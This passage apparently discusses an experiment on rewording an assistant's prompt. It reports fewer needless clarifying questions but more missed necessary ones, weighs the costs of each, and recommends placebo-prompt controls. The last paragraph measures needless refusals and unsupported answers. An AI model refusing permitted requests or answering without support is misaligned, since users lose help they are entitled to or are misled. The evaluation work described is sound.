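Compared with the rerun, the new prompt led to 58 fewer clarifying questions across the two models and 12 more cases where the assistant should have asked and didn't. The figure of 58 covers all clarifying questions, needed or not, so it somewhat overstates the benefit. Replies also became longer and cited more sources.

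The change may still cost more than it saves. If each needless question costs a shop $1 in customer patience, and half of the necessary questions the model fails to ask lead to a $60 mistake, the change saves $58 in needless questions but costs $360 in mistakes. Jiang and colleagues let their experts decide whether to deploy the new prompt instead of deploying it automatically.

Their experiment doesn't show which part of the rewrite made the difference. Replies also changed on questions the rewrite wasn't meant to affect, so almost any edit to the prompt might have had some effect. They recommend adding a placebo prompt, whose edit should make no difference. A team testing a new instruction to abstain could run the old prompt twice, the new prompt once, and a version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length once, then compare unsupported answers and needless refusals across the four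 runs.
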